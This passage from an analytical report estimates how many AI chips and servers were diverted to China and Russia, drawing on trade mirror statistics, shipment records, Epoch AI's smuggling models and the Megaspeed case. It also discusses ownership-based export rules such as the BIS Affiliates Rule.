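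The test probably misses much rerouting. It counts only goods from the EU, so American chips that went through Türkiye are part of the comparison group. It leaves out Armenia and Kyrgyzstan, two of the three countries in the 2023 study, and it couldn't include Iran, which had not reported its trade for 2023 and 2024. Goods unloaded in Russia on their way to Kazakhstan would not appear as Kazakh imports. Ito acknowledges that six-digit statistics can't fully separate reexports from local products.

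### Why the estimates differ

The studies do not count the same things, as the table shows.

| Study | Records used | Routes covered | Data end | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chupilkin and colleagues | Exporters' statistics | Armenia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan | December 2022 | Extra exports to the three equal about 10% of the fall in direct exports |
| Egorov and colleagues | Russian customs data | All countries that supply Russia | December 2023 | About half of the fall offset, almost all by rerouting |
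| Ito | UN trade database | Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, China, India, Türkiye | 2024 | Doubling imports from the EU goes with about 2% more exports to Russia |

Suppose that Russia's direct imports of banned goods fall by $100 million. Traders reroute $10 million of them through Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan and $25 million through Türkiye, China and the Gulf, while Chinese factories sell Russia $15 million of their own substitutes. Economists could correctly put the share of the loss made up at 10%, 35% or 50%, depending on whether they count only goods rerouted through the first three countries, Western goods on every route, or all replacements.

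The 10% estimate also covers only the first ten months of the war, when traders were still setting up new routes. Chupilkin and colleagues found that Chinese and Turkish exports to Russia took two to four months to pick up. Ito's totals suggest a delay too, since growth in friendly countries' exports of sanctioned goods matched about half of the $20 billion fall in EU exports in 2022 and nearly all of the further fall in 2023.

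Egorov and colleagues attribute the growth in shipments from friendly countries to Russia almost entirely to rerouting, while Ito attributes most of it to new suppliers. The Russian customs data are better evidence on this point because they give each item's country of origin, which Ito had to infer from how two totals moved together. However, importers can declare a false origin, and Chinese manufacturers may have gained market share in 2024, after the Russian data end.

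### Server trade between Malaysia and China

Difference-in-differences works badly for AI chips because no good comparison group exists. Demand for AI servers rose sharply worldwide soon after the United States restricted sales to China in October 2022, and no unrestricted product would have grown at the same rate.

The surge in Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia is weak evidence about where the computers went next. According to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*, Taiwan sent Malaysia computer systems worth $3.4 million in March 2023, $402 million in March 2024 and $1.87 billion in March 2025. Smugglers could have bought some of these, but Malaysia was also rapidly building data centers. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, puts data center investment there at RM1.25 billion in 2021 and RM95.8 billion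 in the first half of 2026. Buyers also had a reason to stock up in March 2025, because the AI Diffusion Rule was due to restrict sales to Malaysia two months later.

Mirror statistics, which are two countries' records of the same trade, bear more directly on that question. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, written by Juniewicz for the research institute Epoch AI in September 2026, compares Chinese and Malaysian records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

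At the price of the Thai order, about $227,000 a server, the missing $3.2 billion would buy roughly 14,000 servers. If each held eight chips, that would be about 113,000 chips. This is well below the low end of Epoch AI's range for all smuggling to China through 2025, which *Geopolitics of AI* gives as 290,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many Nvidia H100 chips). The missing $3.2 billion may also overlap with the Super Micro case, in which prosecutors say a Southeast Asian company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers in the same two years, so adding the two figures could count the same machines twice.

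### Innocent explanations for the gap

Differences in valuation can explain only a small part of the gap unless exporters deliberately understated their prices. Exporting countries usually value goods as loaded onto the ship or plane, while importing countries add freight and insurance. The World Bank's *Malaysia Trade* lists Malaysia's exports and imports this way. If freight and insurance added 10%, Malaysia's $0.6 billion would become $0.66 billion, and the gap would still be more than $3.1 billion. A reseller's profit could add more, but to explain the whole gap, Chinese importers would have to declare over six times the value recorded in Malaysia.

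TrendForce, a market research firm, notes that the customs heading for computers, 8471, covers everything from cheap laptops to Nvidia's most expensive AI servers. Graphics cards and AI accelerators come under a separate heading for computer parts, 8473. A Malaysian exporter could in good faith classify a partly assembled server as parts while the Chinese importer classifies it as a computer.

Smugglers can also misdeclare servers. In June 2026 Malaysian customs seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport that had been declared as "computer components". They were bound for another destination in Asia, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), which gives the price in Singapore dollars. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a seizure, reported that October, of servers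 declared as electric components. If such shipments had reached China and importers had declared them correctly, they would have produced the kind of gap that Juniewicz found. Both seizures took place after the period she studied, so they are evidence that smugglers use this method, but not of how often they used it in 2024 and 2025.

**Transit and reexports.** Statistical offices differ in how they treat goods that only pass through a port or a free-trade zone. If Malaysia left such goods out of its export figures while China counted them as imports from Malaysia, the two countries' figures would differ even if every exporter declared its goods honestly to Malaysian customs. The trade could still break US rules.

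**Country of origin.** A Malaysian-made server might go to a distributor in Hong Kong and then to Shenzhen. Malaysia would record an export to Hong Kong, but if China recorded imports by country of origin, it would record an import from Malaysia, and the two countries' figures would not match. Malaysia makes many servers. TrendForce (2025) reports that Super Micro's new capacity in Johor, enough for as many as 5,000 racks a month, was in use by late 2024, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn has assembled racks there since 2023. Origin-based figures could also miss much of the smuggling, because China would record a Taiwanese-made server smuggled through Malaysia as an import from Taiwan if the importer declared its origin truthfully.

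Many servers can also go to China lawfully. Some contain no restricted chips, and Nvidia designed one chip, the H20, to comply with the rules for China. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* dates the extra licence requirement for the H20 to April 2025, so H20 servers sent before then may account for some of China's recorded imports. Their sellers had no obvious reason to hide them from Malaysian customs, so these servers could explain the $3.8 billion better than the gap.

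Several comparisons would help to separate these explanations. If Malaysian exporters declared servers as parts, Malaysia should have recorded more exports of computer parts to China than China recorded as imports from Malaysia. If the servers went through Hong Kong, Malaysia's recorded exports to Hong Kong should be large enough to include them. Timing could be even more informative, because Malaysia's permit requirement of July 2025 gave smugglers a new reason to lie to its customs officers. A gap that widened after that month would suggest concealment. If the gap was just as wide in early 2024, a difference in recording practices would better fit the data, although smugglers already had some reason to avoid leaving a trail.

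Until someone makes these comparisons, it seems likely that smuggled AI servers account for part of the gap, given the prosecutions and seizures. The $3.2 billion is a poor guide to the value of smuggled servers because it could include much lawful trade, and it leaves out any server that Chinese importers also mislabelled or that reached China from another country.

KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* reports that China's imports of chipmaking equipment from Malaysia more than doubled in 2025, to $3.4 billion, and that imports from Singapore rose by over 17%, to $5.7 billion. Imports from the United States fell by more than 34%, to about $2 billion. American toolmakers also produce in Southeast Asia, so much of what looks like evasion may be a change in where they build and ship their machines. Moving production does not always remove the need for a licence, as the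 Applied Materials case shows, and country totals do not record licences.

### Records of individual shipments

Some commercial databases list individual shipments, with the sender, the recipient and a description of the goods. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Southeast Asian trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one AI server.

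That is less than half a percent of Epoch AI's gap, even though the C4ADS figure covers three countries and an additional year. The two results are compatible because C4ADS counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents, so its sample would miss a server declared as electric components. C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume, and the seizures in Malaysia support that.

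A smaller investigation, All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), produced similar evidence on six shipments of A100 and H100 chips to two Chinese companies, worth $642,060 in total. One trail ran from a Vietnamese company to a Chinese company, both named Etron. A seller who compared the names could have asked before shipping about the connection, which Vietnam's trade totals would not have revealed.

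Shipment records can also link a company's imports to its exports. C4ADS, working for a New York Times investigation, found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips and to export similar hardware. This comes much closer to showing onward transfer than two national totals that rise together, although matching descriptions do not prove that the machines were the same.

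On November 30, 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said that it had shipped to Malaysia a server with banned Nvidia chips that was later found in Shanghai, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). Tracing a single server, for example by its serial number, gives stronger evidence about its first buyer than billions of dollars in unexplained trade, but the server may still have passed through several innocent parties before someone broke the rules.

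Shipment records also have gaps. Coverage varies by country, descriptions can be false, and the records may not show whether the sender had a licence. A chip shipped to Hong Kong could be a faulty part being returned for repair, and a company whose export records never mention Nvidia may still be shipping Nvidia chips under other descriptions.

### From a country's trade to one buyer

Suppose that 50 Malaysian companies import servers worth $16 billion and that $3.2 billion worth of them go on to China unlawfully. A fifth of the servers by value is diverted, but the share of companies that divert any could be anywhere from 2% to 100%. One large company might have sold the whole $3.2 billion, or all 50 might have sold a fifth of their stock. A seller who assumed that each buyer had a 20% chance of diverting would greatly overestimate the risk from most buyers in the first case and greatly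 underestimate the risk from every buyer in the second.

The first possibility is plausible, because one or two buyers as large as the one in the Super Micro case could produce most of a gap as large as that between Malaysia and China. A regulator concerned with the total computing power reaching China would want the share by value, while a seller judging a new customer would want the share of buyers, which trade totals do not show.

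Country-level flows are still a useful starting point. The studies of Russia strongly suggest that resale is not rare among companies that import sanctioned goods into Russia's neighbours, and they identify some of the products where it is most likely. A Kyrgyz company that placed its first order in April 2022 for one of the 200 or so heavily rerouted products deserved more scrutiny than a long-standing customer buying the same amount of something else. That judgement depends as much on what the seller knows about the company as on the trade figures.

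The figures are also published late. *The Eurasian roundabout* came out ten months after its data ended, and Juniewicz published in September 2026 on trade that began in January 2024. Sellers would have had no figures to consult for the earliest orders through a new route.

Trade statistics do not record transfers within a country. They also omit remote use by customers abroad, which may be extensive. Teoh reports an industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market, and Malaysian rules do not require data centers to disclose their end users.

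Malaysia's customs service could help fill some of these gaps. In November 2026 the trade ministry said it was checking with customs whether any imported chips had since left the country, and if so, whether they had left lawfully. Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, so officials would have to start from customs declarations. By matching each company's imports with its exports, they could identify the buyers that sent servers abroad and the much larger group with no recorded exports. Inspectors could then visit a sample of that larger group to check whether the servers are still there.

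## Estimates of how much diversion goes undetected

Court files, inspections and trade records all miss an unknown amount of diversion, so any estimate of the total is partly a guess. The most detailed attempt for AI chips is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026). Its median estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. These figures exclude chips abroad that Chinese customers use remotely.

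Epoch AI estimated the same flow twice, once from chips leaving legitimate trade and once from chips on sale in China. Both estimates use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain input from a range the researchers consider plausible and calculates the total. The median and the interval summarize these totals.

### Scaling up from known cases

The first estimate starts with public allegations from indictments and journalism, which cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The second number is larger because newer chips are more powerful. The Super Micro case accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed for about 111,000, together 89% of the total. Ten smaller cases make up the rest.

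Some allegations will turn out to be false or exaggerated, so Epoch AI applies a discount, with a median of 80% for the share that is accurate. It then divides by the detection rate, the share of all diversion that has become known:

estimated total = alleged amount × share that is accurate ÷ detection rate

With 282,000 and 80%, the top of the fraction is about 226,000. The result then depends mostly on the detection rate.

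| Detection rate | Estimated total, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 million |
| 25% | 900,000 |
| 60% | 380,000 |
| 80% | 280,000 |

Epoch AI's report gives the 90% range for the detection rate as 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a footnote. Both put the median at about 25%, so the discrepancy mainly affects the low end of the total. The accuracy discount affects the total much less than the detection rate does. At a detection rate of 25%, varying the discount across Epoch AI's range, from 61% to 94%, changes the total only from about 690,000 to 1.1 million.

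Epoch AI's own median for this side of the model is about 530,000, below the 900,000 in the table, because Epoch AI first discounts the largest cases individually. According to the indictment, most of the servers that Company-1 ordered at the defendants' direction went to China, so Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth did. The evidence on Megaspeed comes from journalists and is weaker, so Epoch AI assumes that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips reached China. Using the midpoints of both ranges cuts the starting figure from 282,000 to about 191,000, and the result from 900,000 to about 610,000. Discounts on the smaller cases and the shapes of the ranges probably explain the remaining difference.

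If the detection rate stays at 25%, this method adds 3.2 chips to the estimate for each newly alleged chip. Yet uncovering a scheme only moves some of the chips in China from the undetected group to the detected one, leaving the total unchanged. Without the Super Micro case, the simple calculation would give about 450,000 instead of 900,000. A careful modeller would raise the detection rate after such a large discovery, but nobody knows by how much.

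### Counting sellers in China

The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Because selling these chips is legal there, many sellers advertise, and reporters can find them.

Most of the inputs come from an earlier model by Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The Wall Street Journal had reported about 70 sellers in July 2024. Grunewald and Fist assumed the true number might be half or double that, and used a range of 38 to 150. They also assumed an average seller moved 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year.

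Epoch AI kept these ranges for 2024 and widened the range for the number of sellers to between 20 and 200 for 2025. It also allowed for much larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the United States was restricting Nvidia's H20 chip and Chinese buyers wanted replacements. The Financial Times had reported that one seller moved almost $400 million worth of chips in that period. Epoch AI then scaled the result up because some Chinese companies arrange their own imports. It assumed, at the median, that 82% of smuggled chips pass through the sellers.

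A rough estimate for 2024 uses the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale. About 75 sellers with 1,565 chips each would have sold 118,000 chips, and dividing by 0.82 gives 144,000. At the low end of the ranges, 38 sellers with 204 chips each would have sold fewer than 8,000. At the high end, 150 sellers with 12,000 each would have sold 1.8 million. Most of that spread comes from the volume per seller.

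The volume range is also the most questionable input. Grunewald and Fist calculated from news reports that sellers averaged about 200 chips a year, and they used that average as the bottom of their range. At that average, 75 sellers would have moved about 15,000 chips, an eighth of the figure above. They included higher values because reporters had described single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because the biggest operations may avoid reporters. Those are good reasons to allow for some very large sellers, but weaker reasons to treat the reported average as a minimum, especially since Grunewald and Fist acknowledge that reporters are more likely to hear about large orders.

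### Combining the two sides

The resale-side estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The interval for the diversion-side estimate is 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI combined the two by drawing a random value from each and averaging the draws, with more weight on the diversion side.

The combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale figure, even though diversion has more weight, because both distributions have a long upper tail. Suppose each estimate is equally likely to be 300,000, 500,000 or 1 million, so each has a median of 500,000. Averaging every possible pair with equal weights gives a median of 650,000, because a high draw raises the average more than a low draw lowers it.

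Averaging also narrows the interval. The combined low end of 290,000 is higher than the low end of either side, which is justified only if errors on the two sides tend to cancel out. They may not, because both sides draw on some of the same journalism. For example, the reported orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips count as known cases on the diversion side and helped to set the volume per seller on the resale side. If Epoch AI had treated the two sides as alternative models and drawn each total from one or the other, the low end would have been between 180,000 and 230,000 and the high end between 1.6 million and 2.3 million. That wider interval seems a fairer description of what is known.

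### Where the detection rate comes from

No one has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI says detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud influenced the rate it chose, but it cites no source for either. It considers financial fraud a better comparison than drug smuggling, and it argues that catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments. The Super Micro case supports this argument, since investigators allege a scheme covering two years of orders.

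The tax comparison is less helpful than it looks, because "detection" can mean several things. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of tax returns. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), these audits implied that individuals underreported their taxes by $145 billion a year from 2014 to 2016. The IRS raised the figure to $278 billion to account for what its auditors had probably missed. By this measure, auditors find about 52% of the underreported tax on the returns they examine.

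But the IRS examines few returns closely. It expected enforcement and late payments to bring in $68 billion of the $496 billion in tax that individuals and businesses failed to pay on time each year, or about 14%. This figure is an imperfect measure of detection because it includes tax that people paid late without being caught and leaves out tax that the IRS discovered but could not collect. In the formula above, 52% gives about 430,000 H100-equivalents and 14% gives about 1.6 million, so the tax analogy narrows the range very little. Both percentages also include honest mistakes, which taxpayers have no reason to hide.

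Even the adjusted tax figure is uncertain. The IRS estimates that noncompliance its auditors miss accounts for almost half of the $278 billion, but GAO found that the IRS had not analysed the causes of this noncompliance.

The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal provided a natural experiment for estimating how much corporate fraud goes undetected. Its former clients suddenly came under much closer scrutiny, so researchers could compare how much existing fraud was found at those companies and at similar ones. If three times as much was found at the former clients, ordinary scrutiny was detecting at most a third of fraud, because even the closer scrutiny may have missed some.

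Regulators could create a similar test for chips. After a distributor is implicated in smuggling, BIS could inspect all its large customers, including those with no warning signs, and compare the results with inspections of other distributors' customers. The comparison would be informative only if the two groups were about equally likely to divert chips, which is doubtful if smugglers chose that distributor for its weak checks. Random inspections would avoid this problem.

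### Why similar estimates are weak confirmation

Two other public estimates are close to Epoch AI's. Grunewald and Fist estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adopted that figure and added its own estimate for 2025. The table gives medians in H100-equivalents, with 90% intervals in brackets. Epoch AI did the conversion for the first column.

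| Period | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 140,000, from Grunewald and Fist | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | No estimate | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Both years | No estimate | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The first two columns differ for 2024 because ChinaTalk counted every chip as an H100, whereas about a third of the chips in the CNAS model were older and weaker.

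The large overlap between the intervals is weak evidence that any of the estimates is right, because the estimates share sources. Epoch AI used the CNAS ranges for sellers and volumes, and ChinaTalk used the CNAS total. If each seller moved about 200 chips a year, all three estimates would be too high for the same reason. For 2025, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both relied on the Financial Times report and the Super Micro case. News of the Super Micro case alone raised ChinaTalk's 2025 median from 240,000 to 312,000.

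The estimates also agree more on the total than on how the chips are smuggled. Grunewald and Fist gave a 75% chance that small resellers were the only major route in 2024, and a 20% chance that cloud companies acting as fronts were a second, with each company buying between 10,000 and 100,000 chips a year. Yet the two cases that dominate Epoch AI's list involve companies that allegedly bought servers on the scale of a data center. If those allegations are correct, the CNAS model may have come close to the right total with the wrong mix of smugglers.

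Such estimates depend heavily on the reports available at the time. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist gave even odds that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later median estimate for the same year was 11 times as high. They had good reason to raise it, because journalists had since described much larger sales, but new reports could change the estimate by as much again.

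A companion article in ChinaTalk used the needs of China's AI companies to estimate the country's total computing power at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, almost the same as the newsletter's count of chips from all sources. This agreement does little to test the smuggling estimate, which makes up only 16% of the count. Doubling the smuggling estimate would raise the total to about 3.25 million, well inside ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Epoch AI's database of chip owners is no better as a check, because Epoch AI added its own smuggling estimate to it on April 30, 2026.

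Some evidence is more independent, but it covers too little. Customs data show a gap between Malaysian and Chinese trade records, but only for a single route. Using Chinese government records, C4ADS found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Those purchases are well documented, but they are equally consistent with a total of 300,000 or 1.6 million.

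### What a total adds to a prediction about one buyer

A seller can use a detection rate to judge how reassuring it is that a buyer has never been caught. Suppose 500 foreign companies buy AI servers and investigators have identified ten of them as diverters.

| Share of diverting buyers detected | Diverters among the 500 | Chance that a buyer not yet identified is a diverter |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 18% |
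| 25% | 40 | 6% |
| 80% | 12 or 13 | 0.5% |

Epoch AI's detection rate can't be used directly in this calculation because it is a share of computing power. Like a share of trade by value, that can differ greatly from the share of buyers. If two buyers divert 100,000 chips each and 100 buyers divert 1,000 each, investigators who catch both large buyers and ten of the small ones have found 70% of the diverted chips but only 12% of the diverters. The known cases are similarly uneven in size, so investigators may have found most of the smuggled chips and still have missed most of the companies that diverted any.

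The figure of 660,000 also includes chips that no foreign buyer chose to pass on, as in the Texas cases, where the customers were invented. Excluding them would require a breakdown by route, which is available for the known cases but not for the much larger undetected share.

How much uncertainty about the detection rate matters depends on the decision. A seller with time to inspect only five customers needs to know which five are riskiest, and the detection rate does not change that ranking if all diverters are equally likely to be caught. A licensing officer deciding whether a 5% risk is acceptable needs the actual probability, which in this example ranges from 0.5% to 18% because of uncertainty about detection alone.

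## Partners with ties to state-backed firms

A buyer with a clean record may still have an owner, lender or customer that wants the goods. American officials worry most about companies in third countries with links to Chinese state-backed firms, which the Chinese government wholly or partly owns, funds or directs. Which government is involved matters because other governments back some of the largest licensed buyers of AI chips. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, for example, owns Humain.

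### Kinds of tie

| Tie | What it means | Where a seller might find it | A common innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority ownership | Another firm holds more than half the shares, directly or through subsidiaries | Company registers, unless the chain runs through a jurisdiction that keeps owners secret | An ordinary subsidiary of a multinational |
| Minority ownership | Another firm holds a smaller stake | Company registers, investors' announcements | A financial investment with no say in management |
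| Shared directors | The same person helps to run both firms | Company registers, which omit people who run a firm informally | Professional directors sit on many boards |
| Finance | One firm lends to the other, pays it in advance or guarantees its debts | Annual accounts, or bank records that sellers rarely see | A customer reserves capacity in a new data center |
| Supply or customer relations | One firm sells to the other | Contracts, public tenders, shipment records | Most large technology companies trade with China |
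| Shared address | Both firms use the same building or campus | Company registers, the seller's own customer database | Company-formation agents register many clients at one address |

Stronger ties are not always easier to detect. Cadence could have found its customer's link to a listed university by looking up the address, but the financing that prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case would not have appeared on an order form. The seller can also have the tie, as with Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company.

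State backing is different from being on the Entity List. Many Chinese state-owned companies are not on the list, and some listed companies are private. A researcher who used the list to measure state backing would mostly measure whether BIS had already found a reason to restrict a company.

### The Affiliates Rule

BIS used to apply Entity List restrictions only to the companies and addresses it named, so a listed company could buy through a subsidiary with a different name. The Affiliates Rule, published on September 30, 2025, extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties. As Miller & Chevalier explain, the ownership can be direct or indirect, and the stakes of several listed owners are added together. The rule also covers affiliates of companies on BIS's list of military end users and of some parties under Treasury sanctions.

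BIS borrowed the ownership test from the Treasury Department, which uses it for sanctions. Under the Treasury's method, if listed parties own at least half of a company, any stake that company holds in another company counts in full.

| Company | Owners | Listed ownership under the test | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong holding company | A 60%, private investors 40% | 60% | Yes |
| Singapore distributor | Hong Kong holding company 50%, local founders 50% | 50% | Yes |
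| Malaysian data center | Singapore distributor 40%, B 10%, Malaysian investors 50% | 40% + 10% = 50% | Yes |

A's financial interest in the data center is 12% (60% × 50% × 40%), and B's is 10%. The rule still covers the data center because the distributor's whole 40% counts, which together with B's 10% makes 50%. If B sells one percentage point to the Malaysian investors, the total falls to 49% and the data center is no longer covered, even though the same people run it.

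BIS tried to deal with such near misses by telling exporters to treat a significant minority stake or shared directors as a red flag. Other authorities go further. Shibolet's *Developments in Global Trade Controls* describes an $11.5 million settlement in December 2025 between the Treasury and IPI Partners, a Chicago private equity firm, in a sanctions case that went beyond the 50% test. The EU's Russia sanctions take account of control as well as ownership.

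The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks. After President Trump met President Xi, the White House announced a one-year suspension, which began on November 10, 2025. Miller & Chevalier noted in mid-2026 that the rule would return that November unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then moved the end of the suspension from November 9, 2026 to January 10, 2027.

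China announced a matching extension on the day the American one took effect. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that Beijing suspended its own controls on 16 American companies and organisations for another two months to carry out an agreement reached in trade talks. The matching periods suggest that the American extension resulted from the same talks. If so, the extension is not evidence that BIS now considers affiliates safe.

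In December 2026, therefore, the listed owners in the example do not create a licence requirement for the Malaysian data center, but it would still need a licence for advanced chips under the November 2026 rule on Malaysia. A buyer whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China has also needed one since November 2023, though it is less clear whether that requirement would apply to a data center with such mixed ownership. The suspension probably matters more for goods that those chip rules do not cover, such as machine tools and sensors.

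Anyone compiling a record of diversions has to date each transfer carefully. If a trader resold a controlled sensor to the Singapore distributor in October 2025, the sale would generally have needed a licence because of A's stake, but the same sale in December 2025 would not have.

### Why ties could raise or lower the risk

The main argument that ties raise the risk of diversion is that they add a motive. An independent distributor that diverts a server earns only the profit on the resale, while one that belongs to a Chinese technology group may also be supplying its parent with chips the parent cannot buy. The parent can also apply pressure by replacing managers or, if it has lent the company money, calling in the loan. A tied company also has a buyer ready, so it does not have to advertise or deal with unfamiliar brokers, and a journalist or informant is less likely to hear of the sale.

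This reasoning applies best to majority ownership and finance. A customer relationship could instead reduce the risk of diversion. If a Malaysian data center rents its servers to a company in Shenzhen, the customer gets the computing power without anyone moving the machines. Such rentals were generally lawful before November 19, 2026, so a company with Chinese customers may have had less reason than others to ship servers to China. The new limit on large rentals may change that, and earlier data could then be a poor guide to these companies' later behavior.

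A company with ties to state-backed firms usually attracts more scrutiny and may have more to lose. Suppose a large cloud company could make $50 million by diverting servers but would lose future business worth $400 million if caught. Diversion would lose it money on average if the chance of being caught was above 12.5%. A small trader with only $20 million of future business to lose would profit from the same deal even if it was certain to be caught, leaving aside fines and prison.

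However, this calculation assumes that the company is trying to make money. A government that badly wanted the chips might compensate the cloud company for its losses or order it to accept them. Whether the calculation holds therefore depends largely on whether the tied company's managers answer to commercial shareholders or to officials, which can't be determined from an ownership percentage in a company register alone.

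A state-backed buyer that expects sellers to check ownership may also avoid companies with visible ties. The Florida defendants allegedly used a real estate company, Janford Realtor, whose records would not have pointed to a Chinese technology firm. If such buyers mostly use similar fronts, visible ties could be a poor way to find diversion for state-backed customers, even if it is common.

### Megaspeed's chips and owners

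Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company named in the December 2026 indictment, is the best-documented large buyer with suspected Chinese ties. It imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures quoted by Epoch AI. That hardware contained at least 136,000 chips. Nvidia counted servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips across Megaspeed's sites.

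The difference is about 50,000 chips, or 37% of the total. They would be worth about $1.7 billion at the average import price of roughly $34,000 each. Some may have been in transit, in storage or at a site that Nvidia did not visit, and some may have arrived after the count. Megaspeed could resolve much of the question by using serial numbers to show where each chip was on a given day.

Megaspeed's ownership is also disputed. The company began in 2015 as 7Road International, the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer, according to ABC News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026), an Associated Press report. It took its current name in March 2023, when all its shares went to Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, who later ran Megaspeed. By November 2023 the public register no longer listed her as a director, and her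 shares had gone to a company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean businessman also known as James Tan.

That month, BIS began to require a licence for buyers with a Chinese parent. The timing may be a coincidence, and a holding company in the British Virgin Islands is not by itself a Chinese parent. But a seller who checked only the current shareholders would have seen a Singaporean owner, and would have had to look back eight months to find reasons to ask questions.

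The register may not have shown who was in charge of Megaspeed. *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, says Huang was the company's chief executive, chairperson and "one of the key controllers" when police investigated her in 2025. Police concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role. They gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore, but found too little evidence to establish an offence over the suspected false declarations. In May 2026 Culper Research, a short seller that profits when a company's share price falls, quoted a Megaspeed employee as saying that she was "actually still our boss". Megaspeed says she left in August 2025.

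None of this establishes a tie to a Chinese state-backed firm. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* mentions such ties in the company's past but does not explain what they were. C4ADS describes a network of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. Some American officials suspect that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in November 2026 that the Justice Department had not reached a conclusion. Singapore did not investigate her for espionage.

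Megaspeed's assets grew about 90-fold during 2024, to almost $3 billion, so it must have started the year with little more than $30 million. A company of that size could not have bought billions of dollars' worth of servers with its own funds, and a supplier could have asked who was paying. The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026) links to another of the newspaper's reports, which describes a financing connection with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. Even a large payment from Alibaba would be ambiguous, because it could be an advance for computing time in Malaysia or payment for servers bound for China.

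### What Megaspeed, Nvidia and prosecutors say

Megaspeed denies breaking export rules. In a December 2025 statement, reported in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), the company said that inspections over six months by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia "confirmed that there has been no evidence of any violations".

The inspections are weaker evidence than the statement implies. BIS officials visited on June 24, 2025 for a voluntary post-shipment check, with Alice Huang present, but an inspector can find no violation without accounting for every chip. The 86,000 figure, and therefore the gap, comes from Nvidia's count. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and did not close it after the visit. According to Gulf News, the Justice Department says it is conducting a criminal investigation.

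Nvidia said in November 2026 that the diversion claims had been "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year". It had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after Commerce investigators asked for its sales records. These positions are compatible, because a careful supplier might stop selling without believing the claims. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave Congress a similar assurance in December, but it deserves less weight because of his personal involvement. He has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. Inquisitr reports that he resigned over it in November 2026 and that Nvidia's board reinstated him less than two weeks later. Blanche has said there is no evidence that he broke the law.

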